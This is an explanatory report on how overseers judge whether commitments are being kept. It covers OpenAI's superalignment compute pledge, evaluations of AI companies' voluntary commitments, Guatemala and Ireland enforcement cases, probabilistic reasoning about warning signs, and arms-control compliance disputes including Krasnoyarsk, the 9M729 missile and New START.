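The refused requests are therefore better evidence of neglect than the percentage. They suggest that the team had work to do and asked for the computing power to do it, and that managers refused while most of what had been promised had still not been used for that work. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Under OpenAI's exit agreements,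 departing staff who criticised the company could lose their shares.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It had just disbanded the team, ten months into the four years, and said that the team's work would be more deeply integrated with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). That summer a group of U.S. senators asked what OpenAI was doing to provide the 20% or, if it wasn't providing that much, what the real percentage was. OpenAI replied that it was still honouring the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. It repeated the figure of at least 20% but did not disclose how much computing power it had provided. NDTV reported that Sam Altman repeated the point on social media on 1 August.

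OpenAI was partly right that computing power used outside the new team could count towards its promise. The original announcement called the team its "chief basic research bet" but also said that many teams would contribute. But the promise was specifically for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe. By 2024 the company was describing the purpose as AI safety in general, which would allow it to count work it had been doing anyway, such as filtering a chatbot's answers.

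OpenAI could settle most of this by listing the computing time it has given each alignment project since July 2023, alongside the total it had secured by that date. An overseer should ask for the list now, while OpenAI can still make up any shortfall before the four years end.

### Scoring companies from what they publish

Outsiders rarely see internal records of this kind, so researchers who compare companies rely mostly on published material. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft.

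The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 480 pairs of scores, and gave a source and quotation for each score. The two scores matched in 363 pairs, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

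The average score was 52%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although it also had the least time to act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for the highest, at 83%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Companies also have the best excuse for silence about security, because describing their defences in detail could help a thief. But at least one company earned each of the three security points, so the others could probably have disclosed something. The researchers also doubted that the commitment made much sense for signatories that barely develop models.

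High scores can also be misleading. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because those that generate neither received the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platform prevents some child abuse from being detected. The commitment did not specify how much protection was enough, so the researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

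OpenAI likewise earned the point for advancing AI safety research. Kahn's reporting could not affect that score because the researchers excluded press reports and leaks, and because the White House commitment did not specify an amount of computing power. The study can identify duties on which companies have published nothing, but a point shows only that a company documented some activity, which may be far less than it promised.

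Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. An overseer can use such a page as a partly completed duty table and check the entries.

### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including press reports, outside tests of models and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The Summer 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June and has 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

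Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The French company Mistral, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI failed. These overall grades mix what companies have written with what they have done:

| Area | Indicators | What the grade mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | 6 | Practice: tests that companies or outsiders carried out |
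| **Current harms** | 9 | Practice: test results, safeguards and incidents, with some policies |
| **Safety frameworks** | 4 | Text: the quality of the published framework |
| **Existential safety** | 4 | Both: published strategies, research and internal monitoring |
| **Governance and accountability** | 4 | Both: legal structure, whistleblowing policy and how companies treat staff who speak up |
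| **Information sharing** | 10 | Mostly disclosure: what companies publish, sign and tell lawmakers |

Each area counts for a sixth of the total, so a company that raised its safety framework grade from a C to a B would gain about 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. It could do this by rewriting the document without changing how anyone works.

The finding that attracted the most attention was that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. It mainly concerns changes to written policies, which anyone can confirm by comparing versions. Reviewers noted that OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These formal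 revisions do not show that a company reached a danger level and failed to pause as promised.

The index provides better evidence of neglect where reviewers could compare a policy with conduct. They judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. In Meta's case, they cited its enforcement of an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. They also criticised OpenAI for using its models widely within the company before outsiders had finished testing them. Detecting that problem requires the dates of the tests as well as a list of those completed.

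The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true and often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It could not grade spending on the security of model weights, a subject on which Wang and colleagues also found little. The panel is not neutral, since several reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI, as Axios pointed out. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards. These objections matter more for the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgment, than for findings that anyone can check by comparing two versions of a document.

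### Guatemala and the need to show an effect on trade

Low scores can embarrass a company, but a court needs proof that neglect breached a particular duty. Governments have brought such claims against each other, and two cases show how much depends on what the complainant must prove under the duty in question.

Under the trade agreement CAFTA-DR, the United States, the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries each promised to avoid any "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" that left its own labour laws without effective enforcement and affected trade between them. In 2008, unions complained that Guatemala was breaking this promise. Their complaint led to the first labour case that the United States took to dispute settlement under any trade agreement, according to *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, an account by the labour rights group ILRF. The two governments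 agreed on an enforcement plan in 2013, but Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of it, and the United States resumed the case in 2014.

Much of the evidence concerned dismissed workers. Guatemalan courts had ordered their employers to reinstate and pay them, but the employers had not complied and the authorities had not enforced the orders. The United States also argued that labour inspectors had failed to investigate properly or to impose penalties.

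In the CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *Final Report of the Panel* (2017), the three arbitrators accepted much of the American reading of the treaty:

- **Pattern.** The complainant must show repeated or prolonged behaviour by the enforcement authorities, similar enough that it is unlikely to be random. Isolated lapses do not count.
- **Intent.** The complainant does not have to prove that the government meant to neglect its laws or to affect trade.
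- **Trade.** It is enough that the neglect gave some competitive advantage to an employer trading between member countries. Guatemala had wanted proof of changed prices or sales, but the panel thought this would often be impossible to obtain.
- **Evidence.** A panel may infer an advantage from the likely consequences of the neglect, without seeing the employer's accounts or knowing the size of the advantage.
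- **Resources.** The treaty excuses neglect that results from a genuine decision about how to allocate resources. The government that relies on this excuse has to prove it.

The United States still lost. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders at eight workplaces, affecting 74 workers. But the United States had proved a competitive advantage at only one of them, a clothing manufacturer called Avandia, and a single case could not amount to a sustained or recurring course of inaction. The panel also found too few proven failures in inspections to establish a pattern.

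The complaint failed because the United States had to show a pattern of cases that each contributed to an effect on trade. Any workplace for which it lacked economic evidence could not count toward that pattern. Neither the United States nor the panel could compel employers to provide this evidence, including their costs.

The text gave the panel some justification. The panel observed that the parties could easily have covered every persistent failure in an exporting industry, but had instead required an effect on trade. They had therefore promised each other something narrower than enforcing their labour laws well. An overseer may still find the result unsatisfactory, since workers whose employers ignore court orders are no better off when those employers gain no advantage abroad.

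The United States, Mexico and Canada wrote the broader rule into their own agreement, which took effect in 2020. The agreement still requires a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction, but a failure counts as affecting trade or investment if it involves, for example, an industry whose goods cross the border. A panel must also presume this effect unless the accused government disproves it. Under the same rule, Guatemala would have had to disprove an effect on trade at the other seven workplaces. A separate procedure, aimed mainly at Mexico, covers the denial of union rights at a single factory and requires no national pattern.

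### Ireland and the unlicensed dumps

Under European law, Ireland had to require permits for waste operators, inspect the operators regularly and prevent illegal dumping. In 1996, Ireland passed a waste law that considerably improved its written rules. The European Commission, which checks whether EU members carry out EU law, still took Ireland to court in 2001. Except on one point, it complained that Irish authorities were not applying the rules.

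The Commission relied on 12 complaints from private parties. In County Cork, an operator without a permit had stored organic waste in lagoons and spread it on land from 1990 until at least June 2002. In County Wexford, another operator had stored waste illegally for about six years, during which courts fined him 100 Irish pounds once and 400 pounds twice. The fines averaged about 150 pounds a year, which he could treat as a cost of doing business. An overseer who counted only prosecutions would have recorded three successes. Some of the other complaints concerned landfills that local councils ran without permits. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN-backed portal for environmental law, the documents in the case pointed to hundreds, if not thousands, of illegal dumps.

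In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that an administrative practice can itself break EU law if it is, "to some degree, of a consistent and general nature". The court rejected Ireland's argument that the Commission could not draw general conclusions from 12 cases, some of which the authorities had since dealt with. Issuing a permit late might resolve one complaint, but would not prove that the authorities had stopped tolerating unlicensed sites. The court also allowed the Commission to add evidence of large-scale dumping in County Wicklow, discovered after its final warning, because this illustrated a failure the Commission had already alleged.

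The Commission still had to prove its case without relying on presumptions. But once it had produced enough evidence of a persistent practice, Ireland had to answer "in substance and in detail". Limerick city council said that someone had left just three lorry loads on a wetland by mistake and removed them within hours. The Commission had photographs, newspaper articles and official letters, and the CJEU refused to accept the council's unsupported account.

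The judges also looked at whether the authorities' inspections could serve their purpose. Inspectors are supposed to check whether an operator is complying with its permit. If the operator has no permit, there is nothing to check compliance against, so the visit does not fulfil the duty to inspect. An overseer who only calculated the number of visits per site would miss this.

The court found a general and persistent failure in Ireland's permit system, and held that this was enough to show that Ireland had also broken its broader duty to protect health and the environment from waste. The Commission did not have to prove separate damage at every site, whereas the United States had needed evidence of a competitive advantage for each Guatemalan employer.

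| | United States v Guatemala | Commission v Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern required** | Connected behaviour, repeated or prolonged | A practice that is to some degree consistent and general |
| **Further effect required** | A competitive advantage in trade | None, once the Commission had proved general neglect of permits |
| **Who had to explain the details** | Mostly the United States; Guatemala only if it pleaded limited resources | The Commission at first, then Ireland |
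| **Help from the accused government** | The panel could not compel employers to disclose their costs | EU law required Ireland to investigate and supply information |
| **From first complaint to decision** | About nine years | About eight years |
| **Result** | No breach proved | Breach |

The Irish rule suits neglect better, because the government that failed to act usually holds the records. It is also fair to the accused government, which can defeat the complaint with evidence that it did the work. Under a similar rule, the accounts of Kahn's six sources might have been enough to require OpenAI to answer in detail rather than restate its pledge. But the rule depends on a court that can draw conclusions from a failure to answer. Without such a court, as under most arms control agreements, a treaty partner can ask for the same details but cannot make the other side supply them.

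A general ruling may also do little for the people whose complaints made it possible. When someone later complained about dumping on an Irish wetland, the Commission declined to take it further. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had already won the general case and that its limited staff were better used seeking structural reform than pursuing each site.

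## Deciding whether the evidence shows a breach

An overseer who has found a rising approval rate, a waiver that never ends or a missed inspection knows that something has changed, but not why. Suppose the Export Office approved 60% of applications in its first year and 97% in its fourth, and has almost stopped inspecting furnaces. Its officials might have made mistakes, run short of staff, understood the rule differently from the overseer, adapted to a safer world, or weakened the rule on purpose. These explanations predict different things:

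| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | Mistakes in both directions; officials correct them when told | Every mistake favours exporters |
| **Lack of resources** | All work runs late; the Office asked for more money | Licences go out quickly and only inspections slip |
| **Honest disagreement** | The Office wrote its reading down early and applies it even when it is inconvenient | The reading changes from case to case |
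| **Reasonable adaptation** | Risks fell before practice changed, or a substitute does the same job | Nobody recorded a reason at the time |
| **Deliberate weakening** | The same people keep benefiting; officials hide the change or continue after a warning | Officials disclose the change and reverse it |

If officials' mistakes were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of 12 in a row favouring exporters would be one in 4,096. Carelessness would therefore be a poor explanation for such a run.

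More than one explanation can be true at once. A minister who wants more furnace sales can refuse to replace the inspectors, and the Office will then truthfully say that it has no staff. The overseer therefore has to ask who decided on the shortage. This is why it made sense for the Guatemala panel to require a government that claims limited resources to prove its excuse.

How a party reacts when someone points out the problem is often the best evidence. After Anthropic found that its filters had not been running for contractors, it disclosed the gap and corrected an earlier risk rating, as one would expect if the gap was an error.

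### When intent matters

Erosion and breach are separate findings. An Office that approves 97% of applications may have weakened the rule while still complying with it, because the words "significant risk" leave so much to its judgment. Replacing yearly visits with sensors may be a breach even if it doesn't weaken the rule. The overseer needs the duty table to identify a breach and the rule's purpose to identify erosion.

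A breach, like erosion, does not normally depend on intent. Officials who forget to inspect a furnace break the rule just as much as officials who refuse to. Intent matters only when the clause refers to it, as the whaling convention's research exception does.

Intent matters more for predicting what officials will do next than for deciding whether they breached the commitment. Officials who made an error will probably stop once they know about it, but those who wanted a weaker rule may try another way. Since motives are hard to prove, an overseer should usually establish the breach first and argue about motives afterwards.

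### How much a warning sign proves

People tend to overestimate what a single warning sign shows. Imagine 1,000 export offices, of which 100 are eroding their rules and 900 are sound. The chance that any one of them is eroding its rule, before the overseer has looked at it, is 10%. Now take a sign, such as a jump in approvals, that appears in 80% of eroding offices and 20% of sound ones. It is four times likelier under erosion, but sound offices are so common that most of the offices showing it are sound:

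| Offices | Eroding | Sound | Share eroding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| **With the first sign** | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| **With a second, independent sign as well** | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| **With a second sign that shares a cause with the first** | 72 | 108 | 40% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds of erosion are 1 to 9. One sign multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 9, or 31%. A second sign of the same strength gives 16 to 9, or 64%.

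Multiplying by four a second time is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that sound offices with the first sign are no more likely than other sound offices to show the second. Suppose the second sign is faster reviews of applications. A wave of easy applications from hospitals would raise approvals and shorten reviews even at a sound office. If 60% of the sound offices with the first sign also show the second, compared with 90% of the eroding ones, the second sign is only 1.5 times as likely under erosion, and the probability rises from 31% to 40%.

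If the second sign, such as a falling refusal rate, is just the first in another form, the probability stays at 31%. Two newspaper articles that quote the same unnamed official also provide little more evidence than one would.

The starting estimate matters as much as the signs do. An overseer who thinks only 2% of such offices are eroding their rules would reach 25% after two independent signs, while one who starts at 30% would reach 87%. Rival governments often start far apart, so they can honestly disagree about the same evidence. An overseer should write down the starting estimate, and the reasons for it, before looking at the evidence.

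### When to act

How sure an overseer needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. If *p* is the probability of erosion, a step is worth taking when *p* times the cost of failing to take it against real erosion exceeds (1 − *p*) times the cost of taking it against a sound office. The overseer should therefore act when *p* is above

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

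These costs differ for each step. The figures below are invented, and only the ratio in each row matters:

| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask the Office for an explanation** | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| **Examine a sample of its files** | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| **Accuse it publicly** | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| **Stop recognising its licences** | 4 | 1 | 80% |

One sign puts the probability of a breach at 31%, so the overseer should ask questions and read files but not make an accusation. Two signs would justify an accusation if they were independent, but not if they shared a cause. Nobody can measure exactly how bad a false accusation or a missed breach would be, but the calculation is still useful because it separates disagreements about what happened from disagreements about which mistake would be worse.

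### How consultative commissions work

In arms control, the parties usually discuss their suspicions in a consultative commission, a standing body made up of their own representatives. The ABM Treaty of 1972 created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments were to consider questions about compliance and situations that "may be considered ambiguous". They would also supply information voluntarily, agree on how to dismantle weapons, and discuss amendments. The commission had no judge, so it could settle a question only if both governments agreed.

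Clarifying the wording was enough to resolve some honest disagreements over the ABM Treaty. Podvig (2000) writes in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* that most American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years concerned grey areas. The two sides dealt with these by writing agreed statements on disputed points, such as what counted as testing "in ABM mode", which gave both sides clearer terms for judging conduct.

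The commission worked less well when one side could go ahead without an agreement. In 1993 a Pentagon review found that testing THAAD, a defence against shorter-range missiles, would not comply with the ABM Treaty as the United States then understood it. The United States asked the commission to agree on a line between permitted and prohibited defences, and proposed permitting any system not tested against targets faster than 5 km per second. Russia also wanted limits on the systems' capabilities, starting with interceptor speed.

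In January 1995, while the talks were stalled, the United States declared on its own that THAAD complied, and it ran the first test that April. Podvig argues that Russia could have filed a formal complaint if it had not been taking part in the talks, but as it was, it could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior". A party that agrees to discuss an unclear clause should therefore state in writing which reading applies until the talks end.

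A commission is also useless if one side stays away. New START required its Bilateral Consultative Commission to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) described holding sessions as a concession that would be inappropriate until the United States changed its "hostile policy". The other side can at least prove a breach of a duty to meet easily, since anyone can count the meetings. OpenAI and the Midas Project had no comparable body for their disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex, so they argued through the press.

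Three disputes show how differently such cases can develop:

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | New START conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | The Soviet Union built a large radar deep inside its territory | Russia tested and deployed a new ground-launched cruise missile | The United States stopped counting 56 submarine launch tubes, 41 bombers and four training silos |
| **Clause** | Early-warning radars must stand on the country's edge and face outward | No ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km | Converted launchers must be unable to fire the missiles, and converted bombers unable to use nuclear weapons; the other side must be able to confirm this |
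| **Defence** | The radar was for tracking objects in space | Russia first acknowledged no such missile, then said its range was legal | The treaty did not require permanent conversion |
| **Forum** | Standing Consultative Commission and high-level talks | High-level talks and the treaty's Special Verification Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission and public statements |
| **Time** | Six years, 1983 to 1989 | Six years, 2013 to 2019 | Eight years from the public complaint in 2018 to the treaty's expiry in 2026 |
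| **Outcome** | Moscow admitted a violation and dismantled the radar | The United States withdrew and the treaty ended | No resolution |

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet government approved a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1979 as part of a new early-warning network. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), it hoped to avoid a conflict with the ABM Treaty by calling the radar a space-tracking station. The treaty allowed large space-tracking radars anywhere in the country. The description was partly true, since the radar would have tracked objects in space.

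The best evidence against it was that the radar was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. The press report *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* quoted a State Department official as saying that it was not the kind the Soviets used for space tracking and was not in the right location. Its antenna also faced across Soviet territory to the north-east, where the early-warning network had a gap.

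Soviet officials privately agreed. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a defence specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote in a reference note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because of its orientation (Katayev 1986). But Moscow continued to use the radar as a bargaining chip. In a November 1987 memo, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, six senior officials proposed a joint halt to work on the Soviet radar and an American one under construction in Britain, which they said was also illegal. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

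The United States rejected such trades. Its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that it had been pressing for dismantlement for more than five years, in the commission and elsewhere, and that no new strategic arms agreement was possible while the radar existed. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation. He said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, but Hoffman called this "a dubious claim" in *The Glasnost tours* (2010), since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo.

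The breach was deliberate, but the motive was less sinister than some Americans claimed. The Pentagon stressed that the radar might be an early part of a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned outright. But in 1986 Robert Gates of the CIA told Congress that such radars were vulnerable to attack and that analysts disagreed about how well this one would suit a missile defence, as Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. A CIA report from that June, which Hoffman calls accurate, concluded that the Soviets wanted to close the gap in their early-warning network and had chosen the site to save money and be near transport.

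American officials did not need the larger claim to show a breach. Gordon noted that even many critics of the Reagan administration's arms control policy agreed that the radar broke the treaty. The officials gave Moscow something easier to deny when they added a charge they could not prove. The signatories of the 1987 memo called all the other American accusations biased.

The Pentagon also claimed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites at Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan. When American scientists visited in 1989, they found lasers equivalent to industrial ones that anyone could buy in the West. In 1987, Soviet officials had refused to let foreigners see the site. Hoffman found that their staff had warned that visitors would realise how old the equipment was. Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of a violation than it seems, because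 a party may be hiding its weakness.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It let a country test a missile over those distances from a fixed launcher on land if the country intended to base the missile elsewhere, such as on ships. The same test could therefore be legal or illegal depending on where the country planned to base the missile.

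American intelligence believed that Russia had exploited this clause. Coats explained in November 2018, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, that Russia had first fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Together the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher.

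Either test would have been weak evidence on its own, because a naval missile could be expected to fly far from a fixed launcher, and a legal ground-based missile to fly a short distance from a vehicle. The tests became strong evidence only when somebody could show that both launchers had fired the same missile. Signs can therefore be stronger evidence together than separately, while signs with a shared cause are weaker evidence together.

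The United States was slow to make this case in public. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and declared a violation in 2014, but US annual reports still did not describe the missile's capabilities in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The United States gave Russia more details privately, including the Russian name for the launcher's chassis. Hardly any technical information was public until Coats spoke, according to DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*.

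Washington had a good reason for the secrecy. Coats said Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the Americans had detected the violation. Knowing the method could have helped Russia hide its next test better. But the secrecy also meant European governments and the public had to trust Washington for more than four years, and Russia could say it had seen no proof.

Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its designation in late 2017, and then said its range was legal. This change of story is much more likely if Russian officials were hiding something than if they honestly disagreed about the treaty. In January 2019, Russia displayed equipment for the missile and gave its range as 480 km, but a stationary display could not show how far the missile had flown. According to Coats, Russia never answered questions about the long-range tests from the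 fixed launcher.

Overseers who need to protect a source can still release the conclusion, the dates and the object's name, and show the rest to a few trusted outsiders. They should decide early what they can release, because evidence published just before a punishment looks like an excuse for it. Coats spoke more than a month after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, and a few days before the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018) reported that Russia would have to get rid of the missile or its launcher, or verifiably shorten the missile's range. Russia did none of these, and the American withdrawal took effect in August 2019.

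### The New START conversions

The dispute over New START looks much more like an honest disagreement. The treaty limited each country to a combined total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. A country could remove some from the count by converting them so they could no longer perform their nuclear role.

By February 2018 the United States had disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, apparently by removing the equipment that ejects the missile and bolting the covers shut. It had also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia objected that it could not confirm the results and said that Washington had removed four silos from the count by renaming them. In 2021 Russia's foreign ministry said that the United States was 101 over the limit (Euronews, 2021).

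The treaty's text partly supported each side. It required conversions whose results the other party could confirm, and that right would mean little if the converting country could decide alone that it had done enough. But a country could choose among several procedures, none of which had to be permanent. It had to demonstrate any new procedure if asked, but could use it without waiting for the other side's approval. American officials argued that Russian inspectors could always check that the tubes remained disabled, but this argument became weaker when inspections stopped in 2020.

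The United States argued that the silos were training replicas that could not fire a missile, so they were not the "full-scale" launchers the treaty counted. That reading is reasonable, but the United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under an earlier treaty. It therefore owed Russia an explanation of what had changed, and a visit could have settled whether the silos could fire anything.

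The dispute could continue even if both sides were honest, because the drafters had written "can confirm" without saying who would decide if one side remained unconvinced, and the commission could not decide for them. Russia then used the disagreement in a larger quarrel. In February 2023, when Washington accused Russia of blocking inspections, the Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the United States should first deal with the more than 100 systems it had wrongly excluded. That complaint might have been valid, but it did not answer the charge about inspections.

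### How American reports grade certainty

The United States publishes an annual report on whether it and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The State Department prepares the report with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, using evidence from the intelligence agencies (U.S. Department of State, 2024). The government is therefore judging many disputes to which it is a party. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one edition for offering little evidence for its accusations.

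A separate annual report on New START shows how carefully officials can grade their findings. The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) used several levels of certainty about Russia's conduct in 2024:

| Question | Finding | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Did Russia admit inspectors, send data and attend the commission?** | It "failed to comply" | None of these things happened |
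| **Did it greatly exceed the treaty's limits?** | No, with "high confidence" | An intelligence judgment, with details in a classified annex |
| **Did it exceed 1,550 deployed warheads by a few?** | It "may have", which was a "serious compliance concern" | Russia was near the limit at its last declaration |
| **Was it complying overall?** | The United States "cannot certify" that it was | All of the above |

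"Cannot certify" means that the United States could not declare Russia compliant, and the procedural failures alone were enough to prevent that. It does not prove that Russia had too many warheads. The findings on procedural failures also depended on the US view that Russia's suspension of the treaty, announced in February 2023, was legally invalid. The United States therefore continued to treat each missing inspection or declaration as a violation. It also stopped sending its own data and notifications in 2023, but described this as a lawful countermeasure.

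An overseer should do the same and state how certain each finding is. A single verdict of "non-compliant" would have grouped the absence of inspectors, which nobody disputed, with an excess of warheads that may never have existed.

### Why small departures are hard to escalate

The warhead question shows why a small departure can go unchallenged. Under New START, American inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed missiles. Russia would declare how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors would choose one missile and count its warheads. If a country secretly added a warhead to ten of its 300 missiles, ten random checks would have only about a 29% chance of finding at least one of them. The U.S. Department of State accepted that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about Russia's total.

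A small departure also does less harm, so an overseer needs to be more certain before acting on it, although the evidence for small departures is usually less certain. Suppose overlooking a few extra warheads would do 1 unit of harm and a false public accusation would do 4, because it might end what cooperation remains. The overseer should then be more than 80% sure before making an accusation, and "may have exceeded" expresses much less certainty than that.

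President Reagan tried to avoid this problem by insisting that no treaty violation was minor. But his administration found it hard to escalate even the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites could photograph. After five years of complaints, it was still only considering whether to declare a material breach, the legal term for a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty.

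A more practical first step is one that does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. A request for information is justified even when the probability of a breach is low, and a refusal gives the overseer a little more evidence. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would respect New START's limits but declined to discuss American concerns about its warheads. Those concerns were still unresolved when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

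An overseer should also keep a running list of small departures. If ten each have a 40% chance of being a breach, none would justify an accusation on its own when the standard is a 50% chance. But if the ten are independent, the chance that at least one is a breach is over 99%. If they all depend on the same disputed reading of one clause, either all are breaches or none are, so the chance of at least one breach is still 40%.

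## Restoring a commitment: consultation, penalties and snapback

An overseer who has established a breach still has to get the commitment working again. While diplomats were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Iklé asked in *After Detection* (1961) what a government would do once it had caught another violating an arms control agreement. He had already given part of his answer in a RAND study. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. It examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go further.

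A milder penalty can deter better than a harsher one if it is more likely to be used. Suppose a country gains 10 units by licensing furnaces leniently, and its partner has a 50% chance of noticing. If the partner's only penalty is a loss of 100 units, but is so drastic that the partner would use it in one proven case out of 20, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × 100, or 2.5 units, which is less than the gain. If the penalty is a loss of 30 units and the partner would use it in four proven cases out of five, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 30, or 12 units, which is more than the gain.

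### From a question to suspension

| Response | What the overseer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Request for clarification** | Asks for missing facts, or for the other side's reading of a clause | The conduct continues while letters go back and forth |
| **Consultation** | Agrees on a reading, or on a repair plan with dates | Either side can stay away or miss the dates |
| **Public finding** | Publishes the breach and the evidence | The other side may dig in, and a source may be exposed |
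| **Limited penalty** | Imposes a fine, withdraws a privilege or withholds a matching duty | The other side may treat the penalty as a cost of doing business |
| **Suspension or termination** | Stops performing some or all of the agreement | Both sides can lose the limits and the inspections |

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs the last step. It defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow, or a violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty, wholly or in part. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others can do so if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can suspend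 the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a serious violation of a disarmament treaty might.

Whether a breach is material depends on the importance of the provision violated, not the size of the violation. If inspections are essential to the furnace rule, a country that stops them could be in material breach even though each missed visit is trivial. But the accused country will usually deny this. The convention normally requires the accuser to give written notice and wait three months. If the other side objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement, and often no court has the power to decide the dispute.

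Suspension also releases the violator from the commitment. When the United States suspended the INF Treaty in February 2019, citing Russia's material breach over the 9M729 missile, Russia suspended it too, including the limits the United States had wanted Russia to respect.

### How snapback works

Snapback makes a severe response easier to use by removing the need for agreement on it. Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council adopted six resolutions containing demands and sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) provided for lifting these measures once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the nuclear deal, known as the JCPOA. It also set out how they could return:

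1. A "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of a problem. The resolution names the participants as China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States, the European Union and Iran. The EU is not a state, so it cannot give notice.
2. The problem must be one that the notifying state "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal. The resolution does not define "significant", and no court or inspector has to agree.
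3. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old measures apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
5. The notifying state can call off the process by telling the Council before then that the problem has been resolved.

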